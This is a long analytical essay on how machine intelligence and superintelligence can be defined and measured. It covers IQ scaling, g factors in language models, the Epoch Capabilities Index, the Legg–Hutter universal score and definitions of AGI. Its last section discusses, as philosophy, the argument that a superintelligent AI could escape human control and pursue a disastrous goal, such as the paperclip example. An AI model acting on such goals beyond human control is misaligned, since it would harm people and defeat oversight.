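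Experts have changed their emphasis too. Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* compares two surveys of expert opinion from 1921 and 1986. Both groups of experts considered learning and adapting to the environment important, but the later group also stressed *metacognition*, the ability to understand and control oneself. The meta-level argument claims a similar ability for people.

### When a dispute is only about a word

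With so many definitions, two people who argue about machine intelligence may simply be using the word differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed testing for this by barring the word and seeing whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was merely verbal.

In a classic example from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that he was north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that its belly faced him the whole time.

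Other disputes survive the test because people care how everyone uses a word. In a 2013 paper, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The two sides can agree on every fact about the horse, and each may be speaking truly in its own sense of "athlete", since only one side's sense includes animals. They still disagree about whether a horse should have the honour of being called a great athlete.

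Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers use the word "athlete" but are arguing about how people should use it. Ben did something similar more openly when he said that "interesting" was Ana's word for "bad". After barring "athlete", the two sides can still disagree about whether the horse belongs on the list.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think many disputes about artificial general intelligence are of this kind. They cite OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Choosing that definition makes economic value the measure of success, so it sets a goal as well as the meaning of a term. They argue that researchers should debate such goals directly and stop looking for a neutral definition.

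In *Language against Communication*, Kabbach (2024) proposes using "intelligence" for what real people do, mistakes included, and "smartness" for ideal behaviour without mistakes. By these definitions, language models are artificially *smart*, and a machine could be smarter than people precisely because it is less like them. Kabbach also concludes that such models could not be expected to pass Turing's test, because they would be too correct. A few months later, GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's version of the test with the help of its persona prompt. The distinction may still be useful, but it did not predict what models can imitate.

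### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they thought this conclusion was straightforward "by reasonable standards", once people clear up some confusions and stop favouring human beings.

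They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It needs breadth, meaning abilities in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They treat intelligence as a functional property that different materials could support, so a machine doesn't have to work like a brain.

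The philosopher Edward Feser replied within days. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three objections to the definition:

- It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply the tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner cannot prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since that would let in fool's gold.
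- It lists the effects of intelligence instead of its essence, as if someone defined water as a clear liquid. Feser thinks the essence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because Chen and colleagues name the areas they have in mind and could replace "cognitive tasks" with a list of examples. The comparison with gold is a more serious objection, because a definition that counts a perfect imitation as intelligence assumes an answer to the question of whether AI systems have intelligence or only imitate it. Feser is right that such a definition cannot persuade someone who draws that distinction.

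But the same problem affects Feser's own definition. He describes no test for telling real reasoning from a simulation, whereas a miner can tell gold from fool's gold by weighing it, because gold is much denser. Feser argues that no test is necessary, because computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic, which cannot be real magic, however good the show, because the magician uses ordinary methods.

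The comparison between intelligence and magic works only if ordinary physical methods can produce neither. Anyone who thinks that people reason with neurons, and that neurons are ordinary physical things, will say that intelligence is unlike magic in this respect. Feser's argument therefore rests on the premise that the Chinese room was meant to establish, and it shares that thought experiment's weaknesses. His account of concepts also resembles Gyula Klima's, which assumed without good support that nothing material can represent a universal.

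#### Barring the word

Suppose neither side may use the words "intelligence" or "cognitive". Chen and colleagues could say that some machines now do nearly everything on a long list of tasks well. Feser may dispute particular items, since he says that programs often get nuances of meaning wrong. But he adds that more data might fix these failures and would only make the simulation more convincing. His conclusion does not depend on how well machines do on the list, and he names no task in his reply that a machine will never perform.

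Their remaining disagreement is mostly the old one about whether a machine can understand. Feser holds that the machines have no grasp of meaning, and so don't form concepts or reason. Chen and colleagues hold that a system with the right abilities has what matters, whatever it is made of. They can state this disagreement without the word "intelligence", so by Chalmers's test it is not merely verbal.

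Barring "understand", "concept" and "grasp" as well would make it hard to say what remains. Chalmers allows that some disputes may reach words so basic that nobody can restate the disagreement in simpler ones, and that this doesn't prove the dispute was empty.

Part of the exchange is also about how people should use the word "intelligence". Chen and colleagues want people to apply "human-level intelligence" to a machine based on what it does, as they would to a stranger. Feser wants to reserve the word for beings that understand. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, want the word to reflect the social side of human intelligence, which a comparison with an individual leaves out. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine with a job needs to know what it can do, and on that question Feser and Chen and colleagues may be closer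 than their titles suggest. Feser's distinction could matter much more when the question is what people owe to machines.

### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists who design tests have mostly avoided such questions. They start from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to every score. In the simplest version, a person's scores on two tests are

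x₁ = 0.8g + e₁

x₂ = 0.7g + e₂

The scores and g all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The terms e₁ and e₂ each stand for everything specific to one test, including luck, and are unrelated to g and to each other. The numbers 0.8 and 0.7 are the tests' *loadings* on g. Since g is the only thing the tests share, their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that g accounts for, which is 64 per cent on one test and 49 per cent on the other.

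Researchers work in the opposite direction, from correlations to loadings. Suppose a third test correlates 0.48 with x₁ and 0.42 with x₂. The loading of x₁ is then √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8, and the loading of the third test is 0.6. This doesn't test the model, because three loadings can usually be chosen to fit any three correlations. With four tests, there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model may not fit.

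Real sets of tests usually need more than one factor to explain the scores. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes how Louis Thurstone found seven "primary mental abilities", such as verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. Later researchers reconciled his findings with Spearman's by placing narrower abilities below a general one. Researchers also distinguish *fluid* ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* ability, which draws on knowledge. Fluid ability declines with age, while crystallised ability grows.

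A good fit does not prove that g is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same correlations. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities, and one test draws on 64 of them, chosen at random, and another on 49. On average the tests will share 31.36 abilities, and their correlation will be 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56, the same as before. Here the correlation comes entirely from the shared abilities, and there is no general ability. Correlations between scores cannot by themselves show which account is right.

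The factor also describes *differences* between people. If everyone in a group can recognise a face equally well, that ability contributes nothing to the correlations, however much intelligence it takes. People use the word "intelligent" in a similar way. Pothos and Widdows point out that nobody calls a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home or a person intelligent for learning to walk, because most members of the species can do it.

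### What an IQ score is

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces modern intelligence tests to Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave French children 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. Early IQ scores were ratios, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 12/10 × 100 = 120. This method made no sense for adults, since nobody expects a 60-year-old to do twice as well as a 30-year-old.

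Modern tests use a person's position in a reference group of roughly the same age. The test's publisher converts that position into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean on a bell curve, and then

IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone who does better than about 97.7 per cent of the group has a z-score of 2 and an IQ of 130. The people who scale the test choose to fit the scores to a bell curve. They could convert the same ranks into some other shape without changing the order of the people. An IQ of 140 therefore does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

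| IQ | z | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.33 | about 1 in 8 billion |

With about eight billion people alive, the IQ scale ends near 195, a score only one person would reach. In practice, the highest scores given are much lower. The publishers of a widely used adult test compared people with a reference group of 2,200 Americans and gave no scores above 160.

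An IQ of 1,000 would mean a z of 60. On the bell curve, about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score that high, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could establish such a rank. If one machine does slightly better than the best human and another does vastly better, both rank above everybody, and the formula can't separate them. The claim that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 therefore has no defined meaning, though it would be clear to say that the machine outscored everyone who has taken a particular test.

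IQ is only a rank, but it is useful. Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that IQ tests predict school results, job performance, health and lifespan. Curry reports that g may predict job performance better than any other psychological trait, except possibly conscientiousness. These findings are about people, and nothing in the IQ formula implies that they hold for anything else.

### When a machine sits the test

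Two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, and a test asks how many runs a batsman needs to reach a century. The pupil who follows cricket has an advantage that has nothing to do with arithmetic. Psychologists say that such a question lacks *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if people with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

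Invariance can fail even between generations. Average performance on IQ tests rose greatly over the twentieth century. James Flynn, after whom the trend is named, thought this happened because societies had begun to value and practise the kind of problem the tests contain. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared older and younger groups in five data sets. They found that the tests did not measure the same thing in the same way in both groups, so the higher scores could not simply reflect a rise in general ability.

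The differences between people and language models are much larger. In many IQ tests, people repeat a string of digits, and most adults manage about seven. The task is useful because people who can hold more digits in mind tend to do better on other tasks too. A language model can copy hundreds of digits from its input, but this is almost no evidence of how well it reasons. Legg and Hutter make the same point about memory and arithmetic questions, which are trivial for a computer.

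A model may also have seen the questions before. In 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on Mensa Norway's online test, but only 116 on puzzles that had never been online. Among people, 136 is in the top 1 per cent and 116 is in the top 14 per cent. If the two sets were equally hard, familiarity probably explains much of the gap. A score can also understate a model's ability, for example when the model reasons well about words but cannot see the pictures.

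The best evidence of a failure of invariance comes from personality tests. Tom Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". People rarely do this, and the scoring relies on that. The models' answers also didn't separate into the five personality factors found in people's answers. The models' total scores looked normal, but they did not mean what the same scores mean for people.

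When a model solves new puzzles, we learn that it can solve puzzles of that kind, which is useful to know. But an examiner who gives a person the same puzzles can also infer a good deal about how she will cope with a lease, a timetable or a new job, because a century of evidence about people supports that inference. Giving machines their own reference group wouldn't help much, as Legg and Hutter note, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and technology would keep changing the average.

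### Is there a g factor for language models?

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in language models. David Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. One factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 0.49. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. They labelled the three reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

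These studies found real regularities, but a general factor among models need not resemble g in people. Suppose small models score about 30 on each of two tests and large models score about 80, with only random variation within each group. The two tests would correlate almost perfectly across all the models, but among models of the same size, a score on one wouldn't help predict the score on the other. Such a factor would mostly reflect how much computing power and data the developers used. Leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same model, so 1,232 entries provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

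Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) later found a general factor in 591 models on 12 tests. They left open whether it reflected *achievement* more than intelligence, since someone can do well in an examination by having studied the material as well as by thinking. The results weaken one argument for the vagueness claim, because if a model that is better at one test is usually better at the others, changing the weights given to the tests will often leave the ranking of models much the same. They provide less evidence about comparisons between models and people, because people's strengths may follow a different pattern.

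### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines many test results into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Companies rarely test their models on all the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

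Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 should score about 73 per cent and a model at 160 about 88 per cent. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable values of C if other models' results link their benchmarks, much as chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings.

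The index has an advantage over IQ because it does not depend on rank in a population, so scores can keep rising as long as someone provides harder benchmarks. But the zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These numbers resemble IQ scores only by accident, and neither measures how a model ranks among people.

The formula also assumes that one quantity, C, is enough to describe a model. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern in the scores that C leaves out. Some models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better at long tasks with software tools than expected from their general level, but worse at vision and sometimes at mathematics. He called this "Claudiness". A single index is a fair summary if such patterns are small, but a buyer who needs a model to read X-rays would do better to look at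 the separate scores. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since untested abilities cannot affect it.

### Defining general intelligence by human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, the best-known model that puts narrower abilities below a general one. The paper's test covers ten abilities: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, for a total of 100.

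The paper gives GPT-4 a score of 27 and GPT-5 a score of 57. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. This breakdown shows particular weaknesses that someone could check or try to fix. Replacing "cognitive tasks" with specific tests also answers Feser's charge of circularity, but it would not satisfy his demand to exclude simulations.

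The total is harder to defend. The psychological theory doesn't imply that hearing deserves the same weight as reasoning. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would give GPT-5 about 97 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, noting that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would be like a person with amnesia. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to overall scores therefore applies to the total, but not to the ten separate results or to the requirement that a machine match the adult on all of them.

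The list of abilities may omit some that nearly everyone shares, because psychologists arrived at it by studying how people's scores differ. An examiner doesn't need to check, for example, whether an adult knows which of two people in the room is speaking to her. A machine that lacked such an ability could score well on every listed ability and still fail at ordinary work. Choosing a well-educated adult as the standard is also a judgement about which skills matter, and a family in Usenge might choose differently.

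The scale stops at 100, the score for matching the adult on every test, so it can show that a machine has caught up with people in these respects but not how far it has surpassed them.

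## Definitions of "smarter than humans" and whether they give an ordering

A definition of superintelligence has to start roughly where Hendrycks's scale ends. It must state whom the machine has to beat, at which tasks, and what tools and time each side gets.

I. J. Good's 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* gives the most demanding definition. The machine must far surpass every intellectual activity of every person, so it has to be better than composers at composing and better than physicists at physics. Good then argued that designing machines is also an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". This argument requires much less than his definition does, because a machine that was superb at designing machines but very bad at writing sonnets could start the process.

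The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed the requirement slightly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the machine must greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" presumably excludes trivial skills. The definition doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed or whose interests count.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the book's website, defines two terms. A *smarter-than-human* AI has whatever "spark of generality" separates people from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top people may still win at a few tasks. A *superintelligent*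 AI is so far ahead that no person or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. Yudkowsky and Soares call these definitions very rough. The word "overall" is probably the roughest part, since it requires a way to add up results from different tasks and they don't give one.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more specific definition in *From AGI to ASI*. Nearly all of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They point out that people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The definition therefore limits the human experts to the technology and textbooks of 2010. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts, well coordinated and working on a single problem for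 ten years. It must also be at least about ten times faster. If there are 20,000 experts, the machine has about a year to beat 200,000 years of expert work.

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | Tasks | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Every person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Not specified |
| Bostrom | Human beings | Virtually all domains of interest | Not specified |
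| If Anyone Builds It, "smarter-than-human" | The smartest individuals | A wide range of difficult tasks, taken overall | Not specified |
| If Anyone Builds It, "superintelligent" | Individuals and real groups | Every practically important domain | Not specified |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Ten years, with 2010 technology |

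A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A machine that outdid every individual chemist but lost to a large drug company might be smarter than human by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but it would not meet their definition of superintelligence or that of Genewein and colleagues. Nobody can stage the contest with the 20,000 experts, but there could be evidence about how it would go, such as a machine solving in a year a problem that a whole research field had failed to solve in ten.

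### Dominance and weights

Good's definition requires the machine to dominate every person, and most of the others require something close to it. Dominance is attractive because it makes the choice of weights irrelevant. Suppose machine M dominates person P. Then for any positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on,

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … > w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

because no term on the left is smaller than the matching term on the right, and at least one is larger. People who disagree about whether poetry matters more than physics will still agree about the ranking.

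When each of two agents does better on some task, their ranking can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two tasks, and agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's lead is 0.5w − 0.6(1 − w), so A ranks higher only if w is more than 6/11, or about 55 per cent. An agent C that scores 0.3 and 0.1 ranks below both A and B whatever the weights, because it scores lower than they do on both tasks. Dominance therefore gives a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs are ordered and others are not.

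Economists face the same problem when they study choices under uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nearly everyone agrees to discard an action that another dominates across all possible situations, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest. One can choose the action with the best weighted average result, choose the action whose worst result is least bad, or minimise the largest *regret*, the shortfall from the best available result.

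These rules rank A and B differently. B's lowest score is higher, 0.4 against 0.2, and its maximum regret is smaller, 0.5 against 0.6. But an average that gives the first task 80 per cent of the weight ranks A higher, by 0.76 to 0.48. The scores alone don't determine which rule measures intelligence.

Comparing agents in pairs by counting the tasks on which each does better may not produce an order. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the last. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the comparisons form a cycle.

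Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats tasks as voters in an election over which of two agents is more intelligent. If the number of tasks is finite, a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow applies. It implies that a voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one task decides every comparison, if the rule respects unanimous votes and ranks each pair of agents without regard to the others.

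Alexander shows why no single task could decide which agent is smarter. For any agent, there is another that earns the same reward on that task by repeating the same moves regardless of what happens. He also shows that fairer rules exist if infinitely many tasks are treated as voters, but nobody can write one down explicitly. Some combinations of votes are impossible, so he thinks there might be a loophole in Arrow's theorem, though he expects it to be hard to exploit. Weighted sums avoid the theorem by using the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but somebody has to choose the weights.

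Several of the definitions say "virtually all", so a machine can meet them without dominating people. This may not matter much. Suppose a machine beats people by 0.3 on each of 99 tasks and loses by 0.6 on the last one. To rank people higher, someone would have to argue that the last task deserves more than a third of the total weight.

### A score that covers every environment

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a list of tasks by including every task a computer can simulate. In their formula, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an *environment* and gets back an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. The score of an agent π is

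Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

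There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. If a question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and its fifth value is 58.

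The score gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. An agent that acts at random would also score low. But nobody can calculate the exact score, since no program can compute K for every environment.

Dominitz and Manski object to the use of Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they point out that people differ greatly over what "simple" means. Legg and Hutter can answer the second objection, because K has an exact value once someone has chosen a computer to run the programs, but the ranking can depend on that choice.

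### The choice of reference machine

Suppose A and B's two tasks are environments with complexities of 1 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/8, and their contributions to the scores are

A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475

B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.30.

If the complexities are 3 and 1 instead, the order is reversed:

A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125

B: 0.4 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.45.

Complexities depend on the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. A task that takes one instruction on one machine may take many on another. Even a small change in complexity can affect the ordering, because complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula. Ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024, and a change of two bits in each complexity was enough to reverse the order of A and B. Legg and Hutter consider the choice of machine a minor matter because one machine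 can simulate another using a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to any complexity, and they expect it to be short for reasonable machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They make the following assumptions:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The agent has finitely many possible actions and can receive finitely many possible observations and rewards at each step.
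- A fixed rule gives later rewards weights that add up to a finite total.
- The environments include all the computable ones, in a class slightly wider than Legg and Hutter's.
- The weights on environments form a *universal prior*, which means that every environment has a positive weight and the weights add up to no more than 1.

A different reference machine gives a different universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved that choosing a suitable universal prior can bring the score of any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

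The reverse can happen to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer can fully run. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its design uses the same reference machine as the test. But it can fail if the test includes an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with AIXI's first move and always gives full reward to an agent that starts differently. Suppose this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and the rest is divided among all the environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has a positive weight, so this is a universal prior. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with another move scores at least 0.999.

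Dominance can't settle the ranking either, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. When two agents first act differently, some environment always rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. So if two agents ever earn different rewards, the first will rank higher under one universal prior and the second under another.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The theorem doesn't show whether sensible choices of machine would rank real systems very differently. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translation program from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the formula gives no ranking until someone makes such a choice.

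Although Genewein and colleagues include both inventors of the score, they write that their use of it "is not literal". They take from it the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with plenty of room above the human level, and they don't calculate a score for any person or machine. They also accept that one could limit the tasks to those of human interest, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

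The continuum depends on that choice too, so it does not support the idea of a single natural line from squirrels through people to superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence is easier to defend, because anyone can understand the contest with the experts without the formula.

### Stating the tasks and the budget

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the claim "this system is an artificial general intelligence" is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies four things: a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and limits on resources such as time, memory and computing power. The paper also rejects "human-level" as a definition, because people differ in ability, education and tools, and they fail at large calculations that are trivial for machines.

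Generality depends on the choice of tasks, and the proof is almost trivial. A system that does well at one task and badly at another will pass a test made up only of the first and fail a test made up only of the second. Still, Majumdar is right that people often make claims about general intelligence without saying which test they mean.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95 per cent of tasks, and it fails at some task. If that task grows to 6 per cent of the mixture, the system can succeed on at most 94 per cent and no longer qualifies. But the change has to exceed the 5 per cent of failures that the definition allows. A system that had succeeded on 99.9 per cent of tasks would still qualify after a change of 1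 per cent.

Genewein and colleagues' definition meets much of Majumdar's demand. It fixes the human opponents and their budget and describes the tasks in general terms. It doesn't specify how often each task comes up, but this matters less if the machine wins nearly all of them.

### Whether intelligence has to be a line

Kevin Kelly objected that people picture intelligence as a line, with animals below us and superintelligent machines above. Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* takes up his argument and calls the squirrel in his example superintelligent. It also considers a reply from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass people in every way. The article compares this to the deus ex machina of Greek drama.

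That comparison confuses what the claim means with whether it is true. Kurzweil is predicting dominance, which has a definite meaning even without ranking intelligence on a single line, but Mind Matters can fairly say that announcing it doesn't make it true. Its evidence, however, is out of date. It argued that AI was stuck on common sense, citing a 2016 contest on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Systems got about 60 per cent right, when guessing would have got about 50. Language models have since done well on such sentences.

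The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies to sceptics about intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He points out that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and so on, and nobody needs an exact definition of strength to see this. But Tyson might beat the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting, in which case there may be no answer to which is stronger. Similarly, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

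According to Alexander, a word like "strong" is useful because the abilities it covers tend to go together. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. He agrees that if grip strength were unrelated to arm strength or to winning fights, it would be fair to give up the word "strong".

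This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter" is meaningless. It helps less in comparing people with machines because, as with IQ, correlations found among people needn't hold for anything else. Alexander adds that people beat chimpanzees, cows and fish at both parts of the SAT, and that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both. But Kelly chose his animals because their strengths are so different from ours and from one another's, and a machine's strengths could differ from ours in the same way. "Smarter than us" has a clear answer if one side is better at nearly everything, as with Tyson and the grandmother, but may have none if each side is better at different things, as with Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

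In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares thought the world was perhaps halfway between a time when AIs were clearly dumber than people and a time when the answer depends on the task. They add that computers didn't reach human-level chess on an exact day, but had clearly passed that level by the time they could crush the world champion. A term with a blurred boundary can still apply clearly to cases far from that boundary.

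### Better equipment or better thinking

Some critics accept that machines may outperform people at nearly everything but deny that this would make the machines more intelligent. They say the machines would do the same kind of thinking with better equipment. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power, all of which look like equipment: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. Dominitz and Manski similarly say that an abacus or a computer that calculates faster than a person is just a device that people use and isn't more intelligent than they are.

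Bostrom's book distinguishes *speed* superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, from *quality* superintelligence, which thinks better at a comparable speed. Suppose a mathematician could think a thousand times faster than her colleagues and never forgot anything. Some people would call her more intelligent, and others would call her equally intelligent but better equipped. Both groups could agree about which theorems she would prove and when, so this part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligent". The definitions in the table mostly concern results, so a machine that achieved those results through speed alone would still meet them.

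David Deutsch argues that no machine could have ideas that people could never understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this with the universality of computers. A machine might be faster or have more memory than a person, but people can build tools that make up for both.

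Even if Deutsch is right, people and machines can differ enormously in what they do by a deadline. A clerk with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a weather forecast. But if a computer does 100 billion calculations in a second and the clerk needs ten seconds for each, the clerk would take about 32,000 years to match one second of the computer's work. Genewein and colleagues' contest has a time limit, so people could be universal explainers and still lose it.

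The comparison with computers also doesn't show that people can understand everything. A person who carried out a program by hand could reproduce a machine's reasoning without following any of it, just as Searle imagines himself answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that people who can carry out any computation can also understand any explanation. His critics have no example of an idea beyond human understanding, but it is hard to see how they could describe one to us if it existed.

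### Reaching goals and questioning them

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a different problem with the word "intelligence" in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They examine a common argument about the dangers of AI:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI might pursue a goal that is disastrous for people, and nobody could stop it.

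Bostrom calls the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. His best-known example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching any given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the word means general intelligence throughout, the second premise is doubtful, because a machine able to question its goals might give up on paperclips. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because the machine would lack an important human ability and might never get out of control.

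The definitions differ in whether they include the ability to question goals. Legg and Hutter's score measures instrumental intelligence, since the environment fixes the reward and an agent gains nothing by asking whether the reward is worth having. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that met it would presumably be better than any philosopher at questioning goals.

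One can reply that being able to question a goal is different from being moved to change it. A chess player may agree that winning a game is unimportant and still try hard to win. A machine might likewise explain well why paperclips are worthless and still keep making them. If so, both premises could be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger if fully understanding that a goal is worthless necessarily weakens the desire to pursue it, but philosophers have long disagreed about that.

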